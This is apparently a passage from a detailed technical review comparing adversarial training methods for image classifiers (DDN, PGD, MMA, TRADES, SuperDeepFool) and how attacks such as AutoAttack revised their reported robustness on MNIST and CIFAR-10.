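
On both datasets, the median alteration needed to fool the DDN network was about 40% larger than the one needed for the downloaded PGD network. The DDN networks were also slightly more accurate on clean images.

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The MNIST baseline figures are the same as those in the group's earlier attack tests, which used the first 1,000 test images. If the other rows are also based on 1,000 images, sampling error could move each accuracy by two or three points, but the DDN networks lead the PGD networks by 11.5 to 36.2 points.

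Changes that look small to people could still fool the CIFAR-10 network, according to Rony and colleagues, who show randomly chosen adversarial examples for it. Only some images had to be changed enough to resemble another class.

### How DeepFool alone would have misled

The next table splits the accuracies at the smaller budget by attack.

| Dataset | Training | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | DDN attack | Smallest of the three |
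|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.5 | Ordinary | 42.1% | 81.8% | 45.2% | 40.8% |
| | PGD, downloaded | 73.0% | 93.1% | 69.9% | 67.3% |
| | DDN | 88.0% | 92.7% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Ordinary | 0.2% | 38.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | PGD, downloaded | 57.1% | 64.7% | 56.9% | 56.1% |
| | DDN | 67.9% | 69.9% | 68.0% | 67.6% |

Testing with DeepFool alone would have made the undefended MNIST network seem twice as accurate under attack as it was. The undefended CIFAR-10 network would have scored 38.3%, when its real accuracy under attack was almost zero. DeepFool overstated the accuracy of the DDN networks much less, by 5.5 points on MNIST and 2.3 on CIFAR-10.

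Testing with DeepFool alone would also have reversed the order of the two defended MNIST networks, making the DDN network look less robust than the PGD network. Their accuracies differed negligibly (93.1% against 92.7%), but DeepFool's median alteration was 5.29 on the PGD network and 4.18 on the DDN network.

Combining the attacks made the most difference on the PGD-trained MNIST network. Its accuracy under all three was 2.6 points lower than under the best single attack, compared with 0.4 points for the DDN network. Each attack therefore missed adversarial examples that another found, which suggests that all three missed others.

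### Different norms

Mądry's group clearly documented how they trained the downloaded networks. *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes training against an L-infinity attack, in which the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3. *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) gives a limit of 8 per pixel on the 0–255 scale. Mądry and colleagues also report some L2 tests in their main paper, where they stress that they had trained the networks against L-infinity attacks. Rony's group gives the networks' source in a footnote but doesn't mention the norm when discussing the results.

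The PGD networks were trained on L-infinity examples but tested against L2 attacks, and the mismatch is large. On MNIST, L-infinity training at 0.3 covers every alteration with an L2 length of up to 0.3, but covers longer ones only if no pixel value changes by more than 0.3. The test allowed any alteration with a length of up to 1.5, five times that. On CIFAR-10, the training limit of 8 out of 255 is about 0.031, and the smaller test budget of 0.5 is 16 times that. The DDN networks were trained on L2 examples, with caps of 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10, and none of the four test budgets exceeded those caps.

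Including the downloaded networks was reasonable. Rony and colleagues considered PGD training the only existing defence with some demonstrated robustness, and using the original group's weights meant that nobody could accuse them of training a rival method badly. The comparison shows that a network trained for L2 robustness can beat a well-known L-infinity defence against L2 attacks, which is unsurprising but useful to anyone choosing between those particular networks.

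### Why the MNIST figure is also too high

Another reason the L2 accuracy of the PGD-trained MNIST network is unreliable is that the network's first layer ignores small changes to dark pixels. Mądry and colleagues found that this layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters act as thresholds, outputting zero until a pixel is bright enough.

This is a good defence against an attacker who can't change any pixel by more than 0.3. If the lowest threshold is 0.4, raising blank pixels to 0.3 has no effect on the rest of the network, even if 784 of them are raised. An attacker limited to an L2 distance of 1.5 can push 14 blank pixels just past the threshold, but choosing them is difficult because the gradient at every blank pixel is zero and doesn't show what would happen beyond 0.4.

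Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist but following the gradients doesn't find them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) compares the loss surface of such a network to a step function, and reports that attacks without gradients succeeded where gradient-based ones had failed. In its experiments, an MNIST network trained for L-infinity did better against L2 PGD attacks than a network trained on L2 PGD examples. A gradient-based L2 test can therefore rank the networks in the wrong order.

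All three of the attacks that Rony's group ran use gradients. Earlier in 2018, Schott, Rauber and colleagues, in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, had tested a downloaded MNIST network from Mądry's group at the same L2 budget of 1.5 with a wider range of attacks. It kept 91% accuracy under DeepFool and 88% under an L2 version of PGD. Under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final answers, it kept 37%, and under all their L2 attacks combined it kept 35%. (Mądry's group had released two robust MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The two teams report slightly different clean accuracies, 98.53% and 98.8%, so they may not have tested the same one.)

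In their own tests, Schott and colleagues found a median smallest alteration of 1.4, whereas they read a median of more than 5 from the L2 tests that Mądry's group had run with PGD. Rony's group found about the same median, 1.39, for its undefended baseline, though nobody had tried the Boundary Attack on that baseline. The downloaded network may therefore have been hardly more robust in L2 than an ordinary one.

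An attack that runs for too few steps can also miss errors. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) gives an example in which the Carlini-Wagner attack makes the MNIST network of Mądry's group classify a 0 as a 5. The alteration had a length of 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and 2.1 after 10,000. Rony's group ran the full Carlini-Wagner attack, so this problem should affect the group's figures less than masking does.

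A lower figure for the PGD network would widen the DDN network's lead on MNIST, but only if the DDN network's 87.2% held up against an attack that doesn't use gradients, which Rony's group didn't run. The Carlini-Wagner and DDN attacks gave similar results on that network, 88.0% and 87.6%, which is mildly reassuring. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks also agree closely on both defended networks, so there is no similar sign of gradient masking.

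### Did boundary examples cause the gain?

The norm was only one of several differences between the DDN and PGD networks.

| | DDN networks | Downloaded PGD networks |
|---|---|---|
| Norm used in training | L2 | L-infinity |
| Limit, MNIST | 2.4 in total | 0.3 per pixel |
| Limit, CIFAR-10 | 1 in total | 8/255 per pixel |
| Attack steps per training example | 100 | 40 on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10 |
| MNIST network | 4 convolutional layers, then two hidden layers of 200 units | 2 convolutional layers, then one hidden layer of 1,024 units |
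| CIFAR-10 network | 4 residual blocks in each group | 5 residual blocks in each group |

A residual block is a short stack of layers that adds its output to its input. The training schedules also differed. DDN training on CIFAR-10 followed a first stage of ordinary training, and Mądry's group describes no such stage.

The PGD network for CIFAR-10 was deeper, which probably put DDN at a disadvantage, since Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks cope better with adversarial training. DDN's longer search probably helped it, since seven steps give PGD much less chance to find a strong example. The higher clean accuracy of the DDN networks is also hard to interpret, because robustness usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat and the networks had learned to resist different sets of alterations.

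Rony's group didn't train networks with the same design and schedule but with L2 PGD, at budgets of 2.4 and 1, in place of the DDN attack. Running the same tests on such networks would show how much the choice of boundary examples contributed. Scores of about 87% on MNIST and 68% on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budgets would mean that it contributed nothing, while scores closer to 67% and 56% would mean that it accounted for much of the improvement. Other researchers later compared the DDN networks with L2-trained ones.

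The comparison with the baselines is much stronger, because the networks had the same design and were tested with the same L2 attacks. DDN training raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 40.8% to 87.2% on MNIST and from 0.1% to 67.6% on CIFAR-10. Differences in schedule can't plausibly explain such large gains, so the method produces networks that resist these three white-box attacks. It lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point on MNIST and probably by several points on CIFAR-10, since the similar wide network of Mądry's group reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

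### Third place in a black-box contest

Rony and Hafemann also entered a DDN-trained network in the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a machine-learning conference contest between submitted attacks and defences. The network finished third among the robust models. Their attacks came first in the untargeted track and third in the targeted one.

The contest, whose rules are set out in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. For each test image, an attack could submit up to 1,000 images of its own design to a network, and it received only the network's decisions, with no gradients or confidence scores. The organisers took the smallest L2 alteration that any of the top five attacks found for each test image, and a network's score was the median of these. The final round used 500 secret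 images.

The competition was in some respects a harder test than the laboratory one. Other teams designed most of the attacks, and the attackers had no access to gradients, so a network could not gain by masking them. More than 60 teams took part, according to *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the entry that came second in the targeted track. The DDN network may also have been at a disadvantage against its own team's winning attack. Rony and Hafemann's attack first searched for adversarial examples on substitute networks, some of them trained with DDN, and examples that fool one network often fool similar ones.

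A black-box result can't confirm white-box robustness, since an attacker with the weights would probably find smaller alterations than one limited to 1,000 queries. The DDN team's third place also isn't evidence that training on boundary examples works better than training with a fixed budget. The winning entry used TRADES, a variant of PGD training, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that the entry's mean L2 distance was 11.41% greater than the runner-up's. The ranking can't isolate the effect of the training examples, because entrants chose their own network designs and training data, and the DDN team started from a network already trained on the full ImageNet collection.

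## Does the advantage remain in the same norm and under stronger attacks?

Most of the advantage disappears on CIFAR-10. In the original comparison, a network trained in L-infinity was 11.5 points behind the DDN network at an L2 budget of 0.5. PGD networks trained in L2 are slightly more robust than the DDN network at that budget. In L-infinity, MMA training looked about as good as PGD training until stronger attacks found many errors that the first tests had missed. Boundary examples do better in L2 on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 they may still give more robustness at large budgets for the same clean accuracy.

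### MMA and PGD training in L-infinity

Ding and colleagues trained and tested each network in the same norm. For CIFAR-10 they always used a 28-layer Wide ResNet four times as wide as the standard version, and they gave PGD and MMA training the same learning rates and number of weight updates (50,000). From each run they kept the version of the network with the largest average margin on 5,000 held-out images. This rule suits MMA training, which aims to maximise that average, but they applied it to both methods.

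They ran PGD ten times on each image from random starting points, with 100 steps per run. Half of the runs raised the cross-entropy, and half raised the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. They then added the altered images that the same attacks had produced against 31 other networks, for a total of 320 altered versions of each image at each budget. They counted an image as robust only if the network classified all 320 correctly.

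In the table, the number after PGD is the training budget and the number after MMA is the threshold $d_{\max}$, both in units of 1/255. The average covers clean accuracy and robust accuracy at eight budgets from 4 to 32.

| Training | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 12 | Budget 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 27.27% |
| PGD-12 | 77.86% | 63.88% | 48.22% | 32.13% | 18.67% | 28.51% |
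| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 28.28% |
| PGD-24 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.11% | 10.00% | 9.95% |
| PGD-24, growing budget | 58.36% | 49.05% | 41.13% | 32.10% | 23.76% | 26.53% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% | 26.87% |
| MMA-20 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% | 28.86% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 29.39% |
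| TRADES, downloaded | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% | 30.46% |

At the usual budget of 8, MMA-32 and PGD-8 are practically tied. MMA-32 leads by 0.71 points, but a second MMA-32 network, trained from different random weights, scored 45.95%, below PGD-8. The gaps are larger at other budgets. PGD-8 leads by 2.9 points at 4, while MMA-32 leads by 4.9 points at 12 and 6.6 points at 16. PGD-12 does about as well as MMA-32 at these larger budgets and slightly better at 8, but its clean accuracy is 6.5 points lower.

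Ding and colleagues emphasise average accuracy, on which MMA-32 beats every individual PGD network they trained. This result depends on which accuracies are averaged. Without clean accuracy, PGD-16 averages 23.21% and MMA-32 averages 22.51%. Over clean images and the two smallest budgets, PGD-8 averages 66.4% and MMA-32 averages 65.5%. MMA-32 has the highest full average because it combines fairly high clean accuracy with some robustness at budgets where PGD-8 has little.

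The stronger argument for MMA training is that the choice of threshold matters less than the choice of budget in PGD training. Raising the threshold from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, while raising the PGD budget from 8 to 16 lowered it by 16.3 points. A developer who doesn't know how large the attacks will be can therefore choose a high threshold without losing much clean accuracy. MMA-32 also did slightly better on average than a vote among five PGD networks with budgets from 4 to 20, even though the five networks take far more computation to train and run.

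Gradually increasing the budget prevented PGD training from collapsing at final budgets of 24, 28 and 32. This schedule uses the same budget for every image at any given time, so PGD training can avoid the collapse without estimating individual margins. The schedule made little difference at smaller final budgets. With a final budget of 8, for instance, robust accuracy at 8 was 46.19% with the schedule and 46.47% without it.

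On MNIST, MMA training had no advantage over PGD training with a growing budget. PGD training at 0.45 failed when the budget was fixed. When the budget grew to 0.45, it reached 98.89% clean accuracy, 93.29% under attacks with a budget of 0.3 and 87.28% at 0.4. MMA training with a threshold of 0.45 scored 98.95%, 92.59% and 85.24%. Ding and colleagues suspect that this task is easy enough for one schedule to suit all images.

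### TRADES

The TRADES network did better than MMA-32 at every budget up to 12, with similar clean accuracy. TRADES minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how much the network's class probabilities change when the image changes from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The first term teaches the network the correct class on clean images. The second penalises it for changing its answer within the budget, whether or not that answer was correct, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. The inner search works like PGD and uses the same budget for every image.

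TRADES, which uses no individual budgets, thus gets a better result than MMA training, but the comparison isn't controlled. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training their own. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard of defended networks, lists it as a 34-layer Wide ResNet with a width factor of 10, while the MMA network has 28 layers and a width factor of 4. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the TRADES network has more than six times as many. Some of its 5.7-point lead at a budget of 8 may come from its size.

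### The missing L2 comparison

Rony and colleagues did not train a PGD network in L2 to compare with their DDN networks. Ding and colleagues did, and tested the downloaded DDN networks alongside their own. The CIFAR-10 results below come from the same kind of combined attack, with 260 altered versions of each image. The numbers after PGD and MMA are now L2 lengths.

| Training | Clean | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.0 | Budget 1.5 | Budget 2.0 |
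|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-0.5 | 89.10% | 65.61% | 33.21% | 11.25% | 2.31% |
| PGD-1.0 | 83.25% | 66.69% | 46.08% | 26.05% | 11.92% |
| PGD-1.5 | 75.80% | 62.70% | 48.32% | 33.72% | 20.07% |
| MMA-1.0 | 88.02% | 66.18% | 37.75% | 15.58% | 4.74% |
| MMA-2.0 | 84.22% | 65.91% | 45.66% | 27.40% | 14.18% |
| MMA-3.0 | 82.11% | 64.22% | 46.41% | 30.23% | 17.85% |
| DDN, cap 1, downloaded | 89.05% | 66.51% | 39.02% | 16.60% | 5.02% |

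PGD-1.0 has a budget equal to DDN's cap. At a test budget of 0.5, the two networks are equally robust, so the large lead in the original DDN experiments came mainly from the mismatch of norms. At 1.0, PGD-1.0 is 7 points more robust but 5.8 points less accurate on clean images. DDN training therefore behaves like PGD training with a smaller budget, which makes sense because DDN moves most CIFAR-10 images by less than the cap.

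PGD-0.5 is a fairer comparison because its clean accuracy is within 0.05 points of DDN's. The DDN network is 0.9 points more accurate than PGD-0.5 at a budget of 0.5 and 5.8 points more accurate at 1.0. However, it is also larger. Both networks have 28 layers, but the DDN network is two and a half times as wide, so it has about six times as many weights. Their training schedules also differed.

MMA-1.0 avoids this problem because it has the same network and schedule as PGD-0.5. In the table, it is 4.5 points better than PGD-0.5 at a budget of 1.0 and 1.1 points worse on clean images. A second MMA-1.0 network came closer to PGD-0.5 on clean images, at 88.92%. It scored 66.81% at a budget of 0.5 and 37.16% at 1.0, beating PGD-0.5 by 1.2 and 4.0 points. This is the best evidence on CIFAR-10 that boundary examples help in themselves. PGD training with a budget of 0.6 or 0.7 might close part of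 the gap, but these experiments did not include it.

The benefit shrinks as the limits grow. MMA-2.0 and PGD-1.0 differ by about a point on clean images and at every budget up to 1.5, and neither is consistently more accurate. MMA-3.0 gives up some accuracy at 0.5 for more at 1.5 and 2.0, but PGD-1.5 loses more at 0.5 and gains more at 1.5 and 2.0.

On MNIST, the boundary methods have a clearer lead:

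| Training | Clean | Budget 1.0 | Budget 2.0 | Budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2.0 | 98.76% | 94.82% | 72.70% | 14.20% |
| PGD-3.0 | 97.14% | 90.01% | 71.03% | 38.93% |
| MMA-4.0 | 98.71% | 93.93% | 74.01% | 39.34% |
| DDN, cap 2.4, downloaded | 99.02% | 95.65% | 77.65% | 25.44% |

MMA-4.0 uses the same network design as PGD-3.0 and does better in every column. Its clean accuracy is nearly the same as PGD-2.0's, and it is 25 points more robust at a budget of 3.0. The DDN network is 5 points better than PGD-2.0 at a budget of 2.0, although Ding and colleagues note that it is larger than their MNIST network. A PGD network with a budget of 4.0 reached 43.44% at a budget of 3.0, higher than any MMA network, but its clean accuracy was only 93.41%.

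These MNIST results come from attacks that follow gradients, and such attacks had made Mądry's L-infinity network look far more robust in L2 than it was. The images made against other networks are a partial safeguard, since they don't depend on the gradients of the network being tested. They lowered the DDN network's accuracy at 2.0 by only 0.14 points and MMA-4.0's by 0.05. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as the Boundary Attack that revealed the weakness of Mądry's network, would be a better check.

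### Why many PGD runs can miss the same errors

All 320 attacks in the L-infinity test were versions of PGD, so they shared its weaknesses. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common causes of PGD's failures.

With a large step size, PGD explores quickly but can't settle on a peak of the loss, and with a small one it may never leave a poor region. In their tests, the loss usually stopped rising after a few iterations, so running PGD for longer didn't make the attack much stronger. Very small steps kept the loss rising for longer but didn't give better results.

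Cross-entropy fails as a loss for attacks when a network's logits are large. If a network with three classes gives an image logits of 10, 8 and 5, and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.13. Multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the network's answers, but the loss drops to about two billionths and its gradient almost vanishes. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Its accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on its cross-entropy, but 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

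Their remedy for the first problem is Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. It starts with a step of twice the budget and adds momentum, so that each move partly continues the last one. In a run of 100 iterations, it has checkpoints after 22, 41, 57 and 70 iterations and then more often. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved and the step size didn't change at the previous checkpoint.

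For the second problem they replace cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, this is $-(10-8)/(10-5)=-0.4$. With the logits ten times as large it is $-(100-80)/(100-50)$, which is again −0.4, so a network can't hide its errors from this loss by scaling up its logits.

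AutoAttack combines four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR, which aims at one wrong class at a time. It makes a separate run for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, and on CIFAR-10 that means all of them.
3. FAB, the minimum-norm attack that DyART uses in training, also aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
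4. Square, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The attacks complement each other because they fail on different networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, FAB found no errors, while Square cut accuracy to 20.44%. Square was the weakest of the four on most other CIFAR-10 networks, but on all nine MNIST networks it found the most errors or tied for the most.

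Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that give the same answer every time. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence and don't claim that it finds every error.

### MMA training under AutoAttack

MMA-32's accuracy fell 5.74 points, from 47.18% to 41.44%, at an L-infinity budget of 8. The table compares it with the PGD network from Mądry's group. The untargeted versions of DLR and FAB aren't part of AutoAttack, but Croce and Hein ran them separately with five random restarts.

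| Attack, budget 8/255 | MMA-32 | PGD network from Mądry's group |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.36% | 87.14% |
| Test by Ding and colleagues | 47.18% | 44.68% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 50.12% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, untargeted | 50.26% | 46.03% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, targeted | 41.74% | 44.28% |
| FAB, untargeted | 47.18% | 45.41% |
| FAB, targeted | 42.47% | 44.75% |
| Square | 55.53% | 53.10% |
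| AutoAttack | 41.44% | 44.04% |

MMA-32 looks more robust than the PGD network under every untargeted attack, but less robust under both targeted attacks. Switching Auto-PGD from untargeted to targeted lowers MMA-32's accuracy by 8.5 points and the PGD network's by less than 2. A likely reason is that an untargeted attack tends to push the input toward whichever wrong class is currently closest. If that class's logit stops rising before it overtakes the correct one, the attack gets stuck, even if it could have reached another class. A targeted attack tries each class separately. It remains unclear why MMA training should make this problem worse.

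Ding and colleagues had seen a warning sign when they added images made against other networks. At a budget of 16, these images cut MMA-32's accuracy from 30.01% to 18.91% but lowered PGD-8's by only 0.04 points. The researchers doubted that gradient masking was responsible, because SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, found no errors that PGD had missed. But they ran SPSA on only 100 images, and it may have had the same trouble as the other untargeted attacks.

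The effect grew with the threshold. At a budget of 8, images from other networks lowered accuracy by 0.20 points for MMA-12, 1.85 for MMA-20 and 3.02 for MMA-32. This weakens the claim that a high threshold is a safe choice, because the tests overstated robustness most for the networks with high thresholds. It also weakens MMA-32's lead in the average. The AutoAttack result at a budget of 8 would by itself lower MMA-32's average by 0.64 points, to 28.75%, compared with 28.51% for PGD-12. A further loss of about two points at any other budget would bring MMA-32 level with PGD-12.

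Mądry's network is larger than MMA-32, which complicates the comparison. RobustBench lists it with the same large design as the TRADES network. PGD-8 would be a better comparison because it had the same small design as MMA-32, but Croce and Hein didn't attack it. If its accuracy fell as little between the two tests as that of Mądry's network, it would score about 45.8%, more than four points above MMA-32.

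AutoAttack changed the results less on MNIST. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the MMA network's accuracy fell from 92.59% to 91.40%, still above the 88.50% of the PGD network from Mądry's group. The difference may be due to the choice of training limit, since the PGD network was trained at 0.3 and the MMA network with a threshold of 0.45. In the earlier test, PGD training with a budget that grew to 0.45 beat the MMA network under attacks at 0.3.

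### DDN, MMA and PGD in L2 under AutoAttack

In L2, the accuracies reported for DDN and MMA drop only slightly under stronger attacks. At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the DDN network's accuracy fell from the 67.6% that Rony and colleagues reported to 66.44%, and MMA-1.0's fell from 66.18% to 66.09%. Croce and Hein also tested two networks trained with ordinary L2 PGD at a fixed budget of about 0.5. One comes from the robustness library of Mądry's group, and the other from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), which stops training before robust accuracy on unseen images begins to fall. The network designs in the table are those that RobustBench lists.

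| Training | Network | Clean | AutoAttack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-1.0 | Wide ResNet, 28 layers, width 4 | 88.02% | 66.09% |
| DDN, cap 1 | Wide ResNet, 28 layers, width 10 | 89.05% | 66.44% |
| PGD, stopped early | ResNet-18 | 88.67% | 67.68% |
| PGD, robustness library | ResNet-50 | 90.83% | 69.24% |

At 0.5, the PGD ResNet-50 is 2.8 points more robust than the DDN network and 1.8 points more accurate on clean images. The PGD ResNet-18 is 1.2 points more robust than the DDN network but 0.4 points less accurate on clean images. Size can't explain either result, because the DDN network has more weights than both PGD networks.

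Training schedules are a more plausible explanation. DDN training ran for only 30 epochs after ordinary training, while the ResNet-18 came from a project about choosing when to stop training. The 1.2-point lead is also not much larger than chance differences between training runs, since the two MMA-1.0 networks differed by 0.6 points at this budget. These results show that fixed-budget training can match or beat DDN training, but they don't show that boundary examples are worse when everything else is equal.

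The test budget also favours PGD, because both PGD networks were trained at almost exactly that budget. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, DDN's lead over PGD-0.5 was under a point at a budget of 0.5 and nearly six points at 1.0. AutoAttack results at 1.0 would show whether DDN keeps such a lead against better PGD networks.

The close agreement between the old and new tests of MMA-1.0 may not extend to MMA settings with higher thresholds. MMA-1.0 has the lowest threshold of the three L2 settings, and adversarial images from other networks changed its accuracy the least, by at most 0.05 points at any budget. Such images lowered the accuracy of MMA-3.0 by 1.2 points at a budget of 1.0 and by 4.2 points at 2.0.

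### Training on SuperDeepFool examples

A better search might give better training examples. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested this by training a network on examples from SuperDeepFool (SDF), which finds shorter alterations than DDN with fewer gradient computations. Their network was a 28-layer, width-10 Wide ResNet, like the DDN network. They trained it for 200 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 images, then for another 60 on SDF examples. They limited SDF to 6 iterations per image and capped the L2 length of the alterations at 2.6.

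The SDF network had higher clean accuracy than the downloaded DDN network (90.8% compared with 89.0%) and larger margins. Under four of the five minimum-norm attacks, the median alteration needed to fool the SDF network was between 1.01 and 1.06, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for the DDN network. The SDF network's smallest median was about 40% larger than the DDN network's. The fifth attack, FMN, gave 1.43 for both, but its alterations were so much longer than the other attacks' that it was clearly failing to find the nearest errors. SDF itself found the smallest alterations on the SDF network, so the network hadn't simply learned to resist the attack used in its training.

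Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images:

| Norm and budget | DDN network | SDF network |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| L2, 0.4 | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| L2, 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| L2, 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| L-infinity, 6/255 | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% |
| L-infinity, 10/255 | 17.6% | 25.4% |

The SDF network does better at every budget, including those in L-infinity, a norm neither network was trained on. But its lead in L2 is uneven. The DDN network loses between 5 and 6 points with each increase of 0.1 in the budget. The SDF network loses 3.4 points from 0.3 to 0.4, then 11.6 from 0.4 to 0.5 and 4.2 from 0.5 to 0.6. If all four tests used the same images, 11.6% would have margins between 0.4 and 0.5, about three times as many as in the intervals on either side. Margins are rarely so concentrated, so one or more of these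 figures may be wrong. The gain of 0.6 points at the standard budget of 0.5 is too small to be strong evidence with 1,000 images.

The curvature measurements are consistent with the claim that the SDF network is more robust. When the loss surface is curved, the gradient at an image is a poor predictor of the loss further away. One measure of curvature, the size of the loss's second derivatives relative to its gradient, averaged 73.99 for an ordinary network, 4.32 for the DDN network and 1.66 for the SDF network. Gradient-based attacks should therefore work at least as well on the SDF network as on the other two, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for its larger margins.

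The networks differed in more than the choice of attack. The DDN network trained on adversarial examples for 30 epochs with a cap of 1, while the SDF network trained for 60 epochs with a cap of 2.6. A larger cap can increase the margins by itself. But it usually also lowers clean accuracy, and the SDF network's clean accuracy was higher, so the cap is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training a DDN network for 60 epochs with a cap of 2.6 would show how much the better search contributed.

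Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues left a PGD-trained network out of this comparison because Rony's group had already found DDN training more robust than PGD training. But that finding came from comparing an L2-trained DDN network with an L-infinity-trained PGD network. The robustness library's ResNet-50, which was trained with PGD in L2, has the same clean accuracy as the SDF network, 90.8%, and scored 69.24% on all 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.5. The SDF network scored 68.1% on a sample that may be slightly easier, since the DDN network did about a point better on it than on the full test set. These results give no sign that SDF training beats PGD training in the same norm at that budget.

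Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues make more modest claims in the appendix than in the paper's headline. They write that SDF training can "potentially outperform PGD-based models" and that they weren't trying to build the most robust network possible. They compared only with publicly available networks and left combinations with methods such as TRADES for later work. They report no repeated training runs.

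Their paper also raises the question of whether the older networks' AutoAttack scores are too high. They built a faster version of AutoAttack by replacing its targeted Auto-PGD with SDF. In their table, the DDN network scores 66.4% under the original and 62.5% under the faster version, and the MMA network scores 67.6% and 63.4%. If these figures are right, the original AutoAttack missed errors on about 4% of images. But according to the text, SDF and targeted Auto-PGD fool the networks on almost the same images, differing on only a handful out of 1,000. The original AutoAttack score for MMA is also 1.5 points higher than the one on the full test set. Until someone repeats the test, these figures are weak grounds for revising either network's score.

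### What extra data and larger networks add

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and replaces that score with a lower one if another evaluation finds more errors. In November 2020, DDN and MMA had the two lowest scores of the eight defended CIFAR-10 networks in its L2 list, and MMA-32 was 33rd in the L-infinity list. The leaders in both norms came from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which used fixed budgets. Several of its entries, all Wide ResNets, differ mainly in either size or data, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of what each contributes.

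| Norm and budget | Layers and width | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 34, width 20 | No | 85.64% | 56.82% |
| | 70, width 16 | No | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| | 28, width 10 | Yes | 89.48% | 62.76% |
| | 70, width 16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| L2, 0.5 | 70, width 16 | No | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| | 70, width 16 | Yes | 94.74% | 80.53% |

With the largest network, extra images added 8.7 points of robust accuracy in L-infinity and 6.0 in L2, and also improved clean accuracy. Increasing the network from 28 layers to 70 and its width from 10 to 16 helped less, adding 3.1 points with extra images. Without extra images, the 70-layer network was only 0.3 points better than the already large 34-layer one.

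The L2 network without extra images is still 8 points more robust than the DDN network. Its much larger size is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A 34-layer, width-10 network from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) is only six layers deeper than the DDN network, yet it scored 73.66% without extra images, about 7 points higher. That lead is more than twice the largest gap between the DDN, MMA and ordinary PGD networks at an L2 budget of 0.5. The 2020 method also trains at a fixed budget, and it perturbs the network's weights during training.

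Scores continued to rise after 2020. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested a network from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and measured 95.7% clean accuracy and 82.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5. The DDN and MMA networks in these lists used neither extra images nor the later improvements to the weight update. Their low ranks are therefore weak evidence of how well boundary examples would work with the same resources.

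## What happens when PGD stops at the boundary or each image gets its own budget?

Clean accuracy rises by two to four points in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, and robust accuracy at the usual budget changes little. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rises more, but accuracy under the largest attacks also falls more. All the methods use PGD or its one-step version, FGSM, so they avoid the extra computation of a minimum-norm attack such as DDN.

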